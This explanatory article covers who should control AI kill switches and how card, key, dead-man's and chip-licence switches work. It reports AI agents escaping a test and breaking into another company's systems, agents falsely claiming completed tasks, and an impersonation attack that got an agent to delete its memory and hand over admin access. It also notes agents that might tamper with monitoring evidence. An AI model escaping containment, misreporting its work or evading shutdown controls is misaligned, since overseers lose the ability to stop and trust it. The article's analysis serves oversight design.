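# Hardware and card-activated kill switches for AI systems: who should hold the authority to shut them down

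## What a kill switch stops and what it means to control one

A kill switch stops a system quickly when ordinary shutdown is too slow or no longer works. Factories, trains, petrol pumps and escalators have long had them. An ordinary shutdown takes a machine through its steps in order and leaves it fit to run again. A kill switch is designed for speed, and engineers accept that using it may damage the machine.

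In artificial intelligence, the term "kill switch" covers a looser collection of devices and procedures. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, the journalist Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, who says that a factory has one big switch that turns off every machine, but that in AI the idea is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". Some of these devices use a physical credential, and a person disables the system by swiping a card, turning a key or letting a chip's licence lapse. Whoever holds the credential has power over everyone who depends on the system and everyone it endangers.

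### From one robot to a whole class of chips

The smallest case is a single robot. Cutting the current to its motors stops it from driving or grasping, whatever its software is doing. The law professor Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* how a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child in 2016 and then went back to its patrol. Within days the mall docked its robots. The shutdown affected only a few machines in one building.

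Stopping an AI agent is harder to define. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can act as well as answer. It has at least two parts, a model that produces text, such as a request to send an email, and a separate program that has access to the email account and carries out the request. Stopping one agent session therefore means cutting off either the model's answers or the program's access to its tools. OpenAI does the first for some customers who build agents on its models. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that an automatic monitor reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can block the rest of a conversation. The review runs while the agent works, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and the block does not undo it. The software firm MuleSoft does the second. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*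 (2026), its product blocks the credentials an agent needs, and a customer can apply the block to a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account.

The next level up is the server and the data centre. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, tells Hall that a local cutoff is technically trivial, since someone can unplug a cable. But *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from a Georgetown University research centre, points out that disconnecting a whole data centre is very different from disconnecting one chip and may do more collateral damage. A data centre can hold the work of many customers, most of whom have nothing to do with the emergency.

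A developer can also stop every copy of a model that it hosts. Whether this stops the model everywhere depends on who has the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company that keeps the weights on servers it controls can cut off every customer at once by refusing all requests. Anyone else who has a copy of the weights and enough hardware can keep running the model. The agent's program may also keep running, and may be able to connect to a different company's model.

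The broadest kill switch in current proposals would act on a class of chips. Nitzberg suggests making each data-centre chip stop working unless it receives a keep-alive signal from the authorities every minute. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips with an "operating license" in 2024. Such a mechanism would stop any model on those chips, whoever trained it. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but they would need hardening against people determined to get round them.

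Stopping the system at any of these scales does not reverse what it has already done. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. The payment may still be in progress after the agent stops, and somebody has to find out whether it can still be cancelled.

### Capability, authority and orders

An AI system can have a separate developer, operator and owner. The developer is the company that trains the model and usually controls its weights. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system for a purpose, whether or not it built the model. The owner has the property rights in the robot, chips or data centre on which the system runs. If a hospital leases a delivery robot from a finance company and the robot relies on a model from a laboratory abroad, the hospital is the operator, the finance company is the owner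 and the laboratory is the developer. Ordinary office software raises the same difficulty. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to push the button when a company's purchased software has AI inside it.

Perez lists six places at which someone could halt a running agent. They fall to different parties, and each leaves something untouched.

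| What someone halts | Where the halt falls short | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The agent's program may still carry out earlier instructions | The model's provider, usually the developer |
| The agent's access to tools | The program may retry, or find another tool | The operator |
| The server running the agent's program | The program can start again elsewhere | The operator or a cloud company |
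| The servers running the model | The program keeps going, with requests to its tools pending | The model's provider |
| The chips | Export controls cover who may acquire chips, not whether they keep running | The chip maker or a regulator |
| The power supply | Logs may be lost, and effects elsewhere remain | The utility or the data centre |

Control in this sense is the technical capability to halt a system, regardless of who is allowed to use it. Stop authority is the recognised right to halt a system or to order someone else to halt it. A cleaner standing beside a robot's red button has the capability but may have no authority, while a minister may have full authority but no means of reaching the machine. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child who has no account on the system and neither the capability nor the authority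 to stop it.

The authority to order a shutdown is also different from the ability to carry it out. Under American workplace law, an inspector who finds an imminent danger in a chemical plant cannot close the plant. The Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order, and the plant's staff then have to carry out the shutdown. An official who orders an AI company to turn off a model depends on others in much the same way. Feldgoise and colleagues use the term "intervention owner" for the party that has technical control and executes the order, which may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. The official needs that party to be reachable, willing and equipped to carry out the order. Giving the official a stop credential (a card, key or code whose use disables a running system) would remove this dependence, but it would also remove an engineer's chance to object that the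 order is a mistake.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar. Only the people the operator assigns to oversee the system may use it, so public authorities cannot.

Perez studied how often each element is missing in practice. He took about 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms, had two language models from rival companies classify each one independently, and settled their disagreements by rules fixed beforehand. In 972 of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a switch inside the system; the rest were decisions by companies, agencies, courts and service providers. In 632 cases, a stop was conceivable but nobody had one available. The missing element was legal or institutional authority in 506 of these cases and technology in the other 126.

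That ratio depends on a coding choice. Perez counted deepfakes and similar content as gaps in the law, but a reader who thinks nobody can reliably screen out such material would count many of them as gaps in technology. The ratio also reverses for autonomous agents, the systems people usually have in mind when they talk about kill switches. In this category, which for Perez includes self-driving cars and robots, technology was what was missing in 30 of 35 cases. The numbers are small, but they suggest that authority is not the whole problem, since someone may first have to build the switch for a robot or an agent.

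### Perez's four questions, and a fifth

Perez breaks any arrangement for stopping a system into four questions.

1. What can be interrupted? He calls this "technical affordances". It includes where and how fast someone can stop the system, and what harm the stop itself may do.
2. Who may interrupt it, under what conditions and against whose objection? This is "interruption authority".
3. What evidence justifies a stop? These are the "epistemic triggers".
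4. Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or disputing a stop? This is "epistemic standing".

The last two, trigger and standing, are easy to confuse. A pressure reading above a set limit is a trigger. Standing concerns whether a night worker's report of a strange smell should count as much as that reading.

All four questions are easy to answer for an escalator. The button stops the stairs at once, anyone present may press it in an emergency, the danger is in plain view, and recognizing it takes no expertise. All four are harder for a refinery. Cutting the power abruptly can release the gas that the shutdown was supposed to contain, so trained staff have to shut the plant down in a set order, using instrument readings. After a refinery fire in 2012, California gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority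 to order one. The rule separates the person likely to notice the danger from the person entitled to act on it, and requires the employer to connect them.

AI agents make it harder both to stop a system and to judge when to stop it. The developer, the operator and the infrastructure company can each stop part of the system, but none can stop all of it, so stopping one part may leave another running. The company that profits from the system usually judges the evidence against it, and a capable agent may tamper with that evidence. The developer, the operator and the users each know only part of what is going wrong.

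The fifth question is who may restart the system. Restart authority is the recognised right to put a stopped system back into operation, and there are good reasons to give it to someone other than the person who stopped it. That person often has to act on thin evidence, while a restart can wait for better evidence and usually should. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, days after the second of two fatal crashes and before anyone had established a cause. It set no date for the aircraft's return. About twenty months later it specified the repairs that each aircraft needed, and flights resumed only after that. Many AI controls have no such path back to operation. For example, OpenAI offers its customers no general way to resume a conversation that its monitor has stopped.

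Someone also has to look after the system while it is off. In July 2013 firefighters at Nantes, Quebec, put out a fire on a parked oil train and shut down its locomotive, as railway instructions directed. The locomotive had been keeping the air brakes pressurized. With it off, the pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, and forty-seven people died.

### False stops and missed stops

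A holder of stop authority can make two kinds of error. A false stop is an unwarranted shutdown, and a missed stop is a failure to shut the system down when a shutdown was warranted.

An escalator's stop button can go unused in an emergency or be pressed when there is none. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Boston-area station, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. Washington's transit authority once kept its escalator buttons unpublicised because it worried that pranksters might press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. Making a button more visible makes people more likely to press it in an emergency, but also more likely to misuse it.

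A little arithmetic shows why. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, M the loss from a missed stop and F the loss from a false one. Carrying on costs pM on average, and stopping costs (1 − p)F. Stopping is the better choice when

p > F / (F + M).

If a missed stop would be 99 times as bad as a false one, the holder should stop the system once the probability of danger reaches 1 per cent, and should expect most stops at around that level to turn out false. Raising the threshold interrupts users less often but lets more real dangers through. For a given quality of evidence, no threshold avoids both errors. Better monitoring can reduce both but will not eliminate them. OpenAI warns that its own monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work.

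The formula also explains why it matters who holds the switch. People tend to count the losses that fall on them. Suppose a developer would bear all the losses from a false stop, in revenue and angry customers, but only a tenth of the damage from a missed one. With the same figures as before, its threshold rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. An official who would be blamed for a disaster but lose nothing in an outage has the opposite bias. Vermeer says in Hall that companies' incentives do not favour using a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build. In Perez's data, nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, and in 340 of those a stop was available but nobody used it.

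Operators can correct for this by setting a rule in advance about which error to prefer. OpenAI now has such a rule for its internal work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that when a monitor raises an alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they must pause the training run or evaluation. The company therefore accepts some false stops, which is tolerable for a test that staff can run again next week. F is much larger for a model that hospitals rely on, and the same rule might do real harm there.

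These questions became practical in mid-2026. In June, the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that the order led to a shutdown for everyone. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Two days later, members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act.

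The question of who should hold the switch has five main answers. The first leaves it with the developer or owner, the second gives it to a government, and the third lets citizens or bystanders use it. The fourth lets the AI system decide when to stop. The fifth requires several holders to act together.

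## How a card, key or chip licence can disable an AI system

Whoever has the authority to stop an AI system needs a switch that nobody else can use. Anyone who can reach a plain button can press it, whereas a card, a key or a signed chip licence limits use of the switch to people who hold a particular object or secret.

No AI developer has publicly described using a card to disable its models. An engineer could still build a card-operated switch from documented parts that factories, government buildings and secure telephones have used for decades. A key switch is an electrical switch that turns only with the right key. A trapped-key interlock keeps a machine off until somebody returns a key to its lock. The US National Security Agency's crypto ignition key was a plastic key with a memory chip, and a secure telephone could not make encrypted calls without it. US federal employees carry identity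 cards whose authenticity a card reader can check cryptographically.

### From the card to the relay

Suppose a laboratory runs a model in one server hall and has a card reader by the door. The reader could check cards in the same way as readers that open doors in federal buildings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes that procedure in *Guidelines for the Use of PIV Credentials in Facility Access*, where PIV, short for "personal identity verification", is the name of the federal card. In the laboratory, the reader would control a power switch instead of a door lock.

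1. An engineer holds the card to the reader. The reader obtains the card's identifier and its certificate, a signed file that links the card to a public key.
2. The reader sends the card a challenge, which is a fresh random string.
3. The card signs the challenge with a private key that never leaves the card.
4. A controller checks the signature against the public key in the certificate.
5. The controller checks that the certificate has not expired and that the issuer has not revoked it.
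6. The controller looks for the card's identifier on its list of cards that may stop this system.
7. If every check succeeds, the controller opens a relay, an electrically operated switch, and so cuts the servers' power or their network connection.
8. The relay stays open after the engineer takes the card away, until someone carries out a separate reset.

To stop an AI system, a person needs both a genuine card and permission to use it for that purpose. NIST draws the same distinction for doors, where a reader may confirm who someone is and still not let them in. A laboratory might issue cards to two thousand people but put only five of them on the list of people allowed to stop the system. Because the system checks that list, whoever can edit it can grant or remove the authority to stop the system.

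The controller should have its own processor and power supply, and no connection through which the model or an agent could send it commands. If the check ran on the same servers as the model, a server fault could disable the switch, and a capable agent might alter the result. Engineers can also wire the relay to need a steady current from the controller to stay closed, so that the servers stop if the controller fails. The opposite wiring keeps the servers running, but the fault may go unnoticed until someone needs the switch. Most data centres have backup power, so the relay has to sit between the backup supply and the servers. Otherwise, the generators would keep the servers running after the mains was cut.

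Cutting the network stops the model from reaching anything outside the hall and leaves the servers and their logs intact, but the model keeps running. Cutting the power stops the computation but may lose the logs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how states could verify and enforce agreements on AI, notes that the operator of a centralised facility can cut power to all its chips from a single point. The weights remain on the disks, however, so the model can run again as soon as power returns. The study also describes ongoing checks that the hardware stays off, which would be a sensible addition to any card switch.

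Trapped-key interlocks are a well-tested way to control that return. On an electric kiln, turning off the power releases the key that opens the kiln door. While the key is out of the power switch, a metal plunger locks the switch off. A person working inside the kiln can therefore pocket the key and know that nobody will turn on the heat. Similarly, an engineer who stopped a model could take a key away, and nobody could restart the model without it.

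This gives the person who stopped the system a veto over the restart. A laboratory that wanted to separate the power to stop the system from the power to restart it could add a second lock and give its key to someone else. Both arrangements depend on there being no stray duplicate keys, so factories guard duplicates closely. Some keep the only spare off-site, and others have to order a replacement from the manufacturer.

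### Why the card should sign a challenge

A magnetic stripe stores a fixed number that the reader checks against a list, so anyone who has copied the number can use it as well as the cardholder can. Radack (2009) warned in *Using Personal Identity Verification (PIV) Credentials in Physical Access Control Systems (PACS)* that most magnetic-stripe, bar-code and proximity cards were easy to copy, and that most readers in federal buildings did not issue a challenge. A serial number printed on a card is even weaker, because it can be copied from a photograph.

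Someone who copies a card's number can also copy the issuer's signature on it, and both remain valid. The federal card carries a signed identifier of this kind. The signature shows whether someone has altered the number, but not whether it has been copied. NIST concluded in its guidelines that reading this identifier gave "little or no" confidence in who was holding the card, and its current card standard no longer allows the identifier to be used for authentication.

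The reader sends the card a challenge r, and the card uses its private key x to return a signature s = Sign(x, r). The controller then uses the matching public key to check that s belongs to r. Someone who records r and s cannot reuse the signature, because the reader will not send the same challenge again. A 128-bit challenge has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The private key never travels between card and reader, so even a complete record of everything the card has ever sent is not enough to copy it.

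The signature proves that the card is present, but not who is holding it. NIST rates a signing card used alone as giving "some confidence" in the holder's identity, and the card with a PIN as giving "high confidence". Requiring a PIN creates a risk for an emergency stop that it doesn't create for a door. Federal cards lock after too many wrong entries, which is reasonable protection against a thief, but an engineer who repeatedly mistypes the PIN in a panic would be unable to stop the system. The card alone is probably better where a false stop would do little harm, but the PIN is worth the extra seconds and occasional lockout where a false stop would cut off a hospital.

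When a card is lost, the issuer can put its certificate on a revocation list or mark it as revoked on an online service, so that the controller rejects it. To save time, many controllers keep a local copy of earlier results, and NIST points out that a revoked card keeps working until the controller refreshes that copy. The local copy also lets the controller accept good cards when the network is down. If the controller required an online check, any network failure could prevent a stop. For a stop card, it therefore seems better to rely on the local copy and accept that someone who finds a lost card might use it before the next refresh. A reset card should require an online check, because a restart can usually wait until the network is back.

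### The agent that obeyed a copied name

A card reader on a wall requires the person using it to be standing there, a protection that doesn't depend on cryptography and that a command sent over a network lacks. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) showed what can happen when an AI agent has to judge who is giving the orders.

For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make several AI agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, persistent memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines, and they were connected to the chat service Discord. One agent, called Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris. A colleague of Chris repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users, and Ash refused and referred the colleague to Chris. The colleague then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused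 again, because Discord gives each account a permanent ID, and the colleague's ID had not changed.

The colleague then opened a new private channel under the same false name. There, the agent had no access to the earlier conversation, including the suspicions it had recorded. It inferred from the name and the tone of the messages that it was talking to its owner. The summary of the case by Shapira and colleagues lists a system shutdown among the requests the agent complied with, although the caption to their screenshot describes the agent only preparing one. The colleague also got the agent to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, change its name, and reassign administrative access. An owner can restart an agent after a false stop, but recovering deleted memory and lost control of the account is much harder.

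This was a single demonstration in a deliberately exposed system. Shapira and colleagues say their set-up ignored the security advice for OpenClaw, the open-source software they used, which is not meant for agents that several people can address. They wanted to show that such failures are possible, not to measure how often they occur. Writing the owner's permanent Discord ID into the agent's instructions would have helped, but only on Discord. They conclude that any agent that relies on the identity a person presents, without cryptographic or multi-factor checks, is open to this kind of impersonation.

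If the system had required a signed response to a challenge, the impostor would have gained nothing by using a new channel, because the private key would still have been on Chris's card. The signature should also cover the command itself, including which system to stop and what should happen to it. Otherwise a genuine approval for stopping a test server might also work on a server that a hospital depends on.

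The experiment also supports keeping the controller separate from the agent. In another case, a researcher pressed the same agent to leave the chat server. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but answered the next person each time because it had no way to halt its own processing. Agents in the study also reported completing a task when the state of the machine showed otherwise. An agent's own report is therefore poor evidence that it has shut down, and much weaker than an open relay.

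### Stop credentials and run credentials

The card in the server hall is a stop credential, since the system runs until somebody uses the card. With a run credential, the system stops unless somebody supplies the credential.

The crypto ignition key is a run credential for a telephone that encrypts calls. The telephone needs a secret number K to encrypt, and the plastic key holds a random number C. When the user pulls out the key, the telephone keeps only K ⊕ C, where ⊕ means adding the two numbers bit by bit without carrying. Putting the key back restores the secret, because (K ⊕ C) ⊕ C = K. Neither the telephone nor the key can be used to encrypt calls without the other, so a lost key is harmless unless the finder can also get to the right telephone.

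In a later version, the machine wrote a new C to the key every time the user put it back. If a thief copied the key, the copy became worthless once the owner used the original again. If the thief used the copy first, the owner's key stopped working, which alerted the owner. The National Security Agency's best-known model stayed in production for thirty years, and more than a million were made before it left the market in 2014.

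An AI developer could encrypt a model's weights on the same principle. Removing the key would prevent anyone from loading the model again, but it would not clear a copy already running in the chips' memory, so someone would still have to cut the power.

The two kinds of credential fail in nearly opposite ways.

| What goes wrong | Stop credential | Run credential |
|---|---|---|
| The holder loses the card | The system keeps running, and the holder cannot stop it without a spare | The system halts when the current permission runs out, unless there is a spare |
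| A thief takes the card | The thief can cause a false stop | The thief can keep the system running after the holder wants it off |
| The network goes down | A remote stop command does not arrive, though a card reader on site still works | Remote renewals do not arrive, and the system halts when permission runs out |
| The holder is absent | The system runs on, even in an emergency | The system halts when permission runs out, even if nothing is wrong |

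Apart from theft, any failure of a stop credential can prevent a necessary shutdown, whereas any failure of a run credential can cause an unnecessary one. A run credential therefore suits systems that do more harm by running unsupervised than by shutting down. It would be a poor choice for a model that hospitals use around the clock, because a mislaid card could cause a medical emergency.

Extra stop cards make it more likely that somebody can act in time, but each one also raises the chance of a false stop. Extra run cards protect against accidental shutdowns, but each one makes it harder to ensure that the system stops when it should. Some designs require several holders to act together, which reduces the danger from any one stolen card.

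A run credential also gives its holder more power than a stop card does, because everyone who depends on the system needs the holder's continuing cooperation. Someone with a stop card has to act to interrupt the system, and the controller can log who did it and when. The holder of a run credential can interrupt it by doing nothing, and outsiders may find it hard to tell a deliberate refusal from a forgotten renewal or a broken cable.

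### Dead-man's switches

A run credential that needs frequent renewal is a dead-man's switch. On many trams, the driver holds down a handle, and the brakes come on if the driver's grip loosens. Every walk-behind lawnmower sold in the United States since 1982 has had a lever that the user must keep squeezed, and the blades must stop within three seconds after the user releases it.

A switch of this kind can fail if the driver collapses and his or her body keeps it pressed. In 2003 a train driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, died of a heart attack at the controls, and his slumped body kept the pedal down, so the train did not stop and crashed. Many trains now sound a signal every minute or so, and the driver has to release the pedal and press it again. Motorboat drivers are supposed to wear a cord that cuts the engine if they fall overboard, but some people tie the cord to the boat for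 convenience, and this has led to deaths and lost limbs.

AI operators would face the same temptation. An engineer who has to renew a server's permission every hour will eventually think of writing a script to do it, and the switch will then check only whether the script is running.

A forum post, *Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, proposes a simple version for AI, in which a mechanical timer cuts power to a cluster of chips unless a human operator resets it, for example once a week. Its main argument is that nobody has to detect a threat and react to it. This is true if the operator is absent, locked out or overpowered, but less true if the operator is present and has noticed nothing, since they will go on resetting the timer out of habit.

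One commenter on the post pointed out that the switch fails if the model, or a person it has persuaded, moves a copy to hardware without the switch. Another worried that whoever controls the reset could blackmail an AI system that had a drive to preserve itself. The post concedes that a superintelligence could get around any switch humans build, and recommends the device for the less capable systems that would come before one.

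A shorter permission lets the holder stop the system sooner, but it also makes a network failure more likely to halt the system needlessly. Suppose each permission lasts for a time T and the system renews it only when it runs out. If the holder decides at a random moment to withhold the next renewal, the system keeps running for T/2 on average and for T at most. If the network fails for a time d, shorter than T, the chance that a renewal falls due during the failure, halting the system, is d/T.

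With the one-minute signal that Nitzberg suggested for data-centre chips, a deliberate stop would take effect after 30 seconds on average, but any network failure of more than a minute would halt every chip it affected. With a permission that lasts a week, an hour's failure would have a 1 in 168 chance of halting the system, but a deliberate stop would take effect after three and a half days on average.

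Renewing early does not remove the trade-off. A system that renews a seven-day permission every day can keep running through any network failure shorter than six days, but it will run for six to seven days after the holder stops renewing. Operators who want both speed and reliability would do better to combine a stop card for emergencies with a slow dead-man's switch, which takes effect if nobody can use the card.

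### Petrie's off-switch inside the chip

A relay or timer controls one building, whose owner has to agree to install it. Chips can also be stolen, resold or smuggled to a place without one. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the dead-man's switch into the chip itself. The design scatters thousands of small circuits called security blocks across each AI chip. Each block does a simple job the chip needs to work, such as adding numbers or routing data, but only while it has permission.

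The block stores its permission as a number, which Petrie calls the usage allowance. This number is zero whenever the chip powers on. To raise it, the block generates a nonce, a random number used only once, and the chip sends the nonce to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence valid only for that nonce and sends it back. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has permanently wired into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance. It then subtracts one for each operation it performs and stops working when the allowance reaches zero, so it needs another licence before then to run without interruption.

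This is the challenge and response that the card uses to prove to the card reader that it is genuine, with the roles reversed. Here the authoriser must prove to the chip that the permission is genuine. The nonce prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. Petrie puts the probability that a new 128-bit nonce will match any earlier one at about 10⁻²⁵, assuming a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day for five years. Those inputs multiply to 3.65 × 10¹² licences, a tenth of the number in the paper, so the probability is about 10⁻²⁶, though both figures are negligible.

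Petrie's design needs no "off" signal, because the chip stops by default. An off signal might not reach a chip that is offline, physically shielded or in an unknown location, but withholding a licence works in all these cases. The shutdown may not be immediate, because a chip can keep working until it has used up its remaining allowance. The allowance is measured in operations, so the delay depends on how hard the chip is working as well as on how much the authoriser granted.

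Because each chip's allowance starts at zero when it powers on, a chip that loses power needs a new licence before it can do anything useful. After an ordinary power cut, a data centre full of such chips would have to wait for the authoriser to issue new licences as well as for the electricity to return. Whoever signs the licences therefore has authority over restarts as well as shutdowns, unless the rules give those powers to different parties.

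The circuits are small. The part that checks signatures takes roughly 9,000 logic gates, and at four transistors per gate, Petrie estimates that a whole block needs about 40,000 transistors. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, which is 0.5 per cent of the total and, by Petrie's estimate, about the same share of the chip's area.

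The large number of blocks is also the main argument for the design's security. An attacker usually has to succeed only once, but with thousands of independent blocks they would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits around them, and then do it again on the next chip. The main aim is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. The chip contains only the public key, so it stores no secret that would let someone forge a licence. Petrie also suggests mixing several kinds of block that rely on different cryptography, or on none, so that one mathematical breakthrough would not unlock the whole chip.

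Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that the blocks can stay so small. Experience with bank cards and payment terminals suggests that protecting such circuits against physical attack takes more area, power and design work, and Ansari considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget with those protections included. Even a block three times the size would take up only 1.5 per cent of an H100, so the extra design work is a bigger concern than the extra space.

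The authoriser's private key is a more serious worry. If every copy were destroyed, all the chips would become permanently useless once their allowances ran out. A thief who stole the key could issue unlimited licences, and the off-switch would no longer restrain anybody. Petrie recommends backups in several places, secure hardware to hold the keys, and different keys for different batches of chips. To cope with network failures, licences should last for days, and operators should have another way to deliver them, such as a satellite link or a hand-carried storage device. As with any dead-man's switch, the longer licences would also let a dangerous system keep running for days after renewals stopped.

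Security blocks can also cause problems for people who have done nothing wrong. A flaw in the blocks could disable chips that are authorised to run. Sending the nonces out requires about 10 kilobytes of data, which may worry operators who keep their data centres off the internet for fear of leaks.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a full-chip kill switch is too drastic, because not every threat requires a complete halt and a halt would also stop other work on the same system. It favours chips that normally run AI at full speed and slow down only when necessary.

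Petrie leaves open who the authoriser should be, but mentions national regulators or the members of an international agreement as possibilities. Technically, the authoriser could be anyone who holds the private key, and the same chip would work for a manufacturer, a ministry or a treaty body.

### From the 2024 proposals to what is ready now

The idea of a chip that needs a regulator's continuing permission took shape in 2024, mainly as a way to strengthen export controls. An expiring licence would let the regulator keep enforcing those controls after the sale, even if the buyer passed the chip on. The Center for a New American Security's "operating license" was one version. In the same year, Kulp, Vermeer and colleagues at RAND proposed "offline licensing", in which a chip holds a time-limited licence that it must renew with a governing authority.

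Under the RAND scheme, as Ansari describes it, a chip whose licence has expired drops to 1 per cent of its performance. The report compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks features already present in a processor. A chip at 1 per cent could perhaps still save its work or run a diagnostic, but would be of little use for a large model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists these licences as a possible countermeasure against developers who spread a training run over many sites. No single relay could stop such a run, but each chip would have to renew its own licence wherever it was.

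Petrie first proposed implementing offline licensing in firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, because this could use the security hardware in existing chips. It would be the quickest option, but a sophisticated physical attack on a single weak point might defeat it. Petrie proposed the embedded blocks to address that weakness, but they require new chips.

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and rated their readiness as "currently deployable" (production systems or working prototypes exist), "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". Ansari put embedded off-switches under "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

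The mechanisms that Ansari considers deployable now mostly provide information or restrict purchases:

- cloud companies' usage and billing records
- software that recognises AI training from its pattern of computing, provided that the customer is not trying to hide it
- rough monitoring of electricity use
- analysis of trade data
- physical inspection of data centres
- export controls
- legal duties to report large training runs
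- suspension of a customer's access by a cloud company

Of these methods, only suspending a customer's cloud access can interrupt a system that is already running. Cloud companies do this routinely, but it does not affect a developer that owns its chips, and a suspended customer may find another provider in a country with looser rules. One component of a chip licence is closer to being ready. The H100 can already check that its firmware carries a valid signature and prove this to a remote party. However, its designers built these functions to isolate cloud customers from one another, and they do not protect the chip from someone who can physically tamper with it.

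Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop licensing hardware, and that the hardware would need another four years to become sufficiently widespread. A project that began at the end of 2026 would therefore reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Older chips would keep working without a licence in the meantime. Petrie acknowledges that the plan also needs substantial work from the leading chip designers. Nvidia, the most important of them, objects to built-in kill switches in principle.

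A laboratory could install a card, a controller and a relay much sooner than remote disablement could be ready, but they would stop only the servers in its own hall. Remote disablement could work across borders, which also makes it hard to agree on. Ansari rates it as needing technical research and as politically "speculative", because countries that import chips are likely to resist a switch that a foreign government controls.

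## The case for leaving the switch with the developer or owner

A developer can usually stop its own model sooner than anyone else because it runs the servers, employs the people who understand the model and needs nobody's permission. On 19 July 2026, a security alert at OpenAI flagged an odd use of internal credentials, and the company began stopping the tests responsible the same day. Most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model, so no regulator or customer had a switch for it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company also quarantined the model's weights, which an outsider could not have done.

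Developers also tend to have the best evidence about what needs stopping. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily its models attacked the surrounding infrastructure during a hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions. An official who had seen only the raw test result might have ordered ChatGPT offline. OpenAI could tell that the danger depended heavily on the test set-up, which it could change without interrupting anyone's service.

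Liability is another reason to leave the switch with the developer. A company that controls the switch has nobody else to blame when its model does harm. If a ministry held the switch, the developer could say after an accident that the ministry should have shut the model down, and the ministry could reply that the developer should have warned it.

The owner's claim rests on property and local knowledge. Someone who buys a robot or a rack of chips expects to decide when it runs, and has to cope when it doesn't. The developer may not know whether a customer uses its model to draft newsletters or order blood for operating theatres. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security advises organisations to list the critical processes that contain AI models and the data and systems connected to them, which outsiders would struggle to do.

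An owner's stop also causes less collateral damage, because it halts only one company's agents. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security tells IT Brew that a universal AI switch would be like shutting down the internet globally, and he recommends that companies focus on the agents they control. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert suggests giving each agent its own identity so that staff can revoke its access to particular resources.

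The software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 per cent of organisations had no tested way to shut down a running AI agent in real time. Many owners therefore have a good claim to the authority to shut down their agents but lack the capability to use it.

### The AI Emergency Button Act

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants the law to require a kill switch but leave the authority to use it with the company, where it is now. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to maintain a way to shut it down. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, describe the switch as "controlled by companies, not the government".

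On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. He argued that an open-ended mandate could apply to search engines and medical software, and A News quotes him asking whether doctors would have to "build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis". Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused, saying that another study could delay action further.

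The next day, Paul said that Congress should hear from people in the industry and debate the rules before regulating something so pervasive, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that Kennedy considered the bill imperfect but necessary, because lawmakers would otherwise never deal with the issue.

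Careful drafting could address Paul's example about doctors. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the rival AI Kill Switch Act in the House covers only systems that used more than $100 million of computing in training and brought their provider at least $500 million in the previous year. Few prescription checkers would meet both thresholds. Paul's complaint about procedure is harder to answer, because when a bill passes without debate, no one discusses what counts as a working switch.

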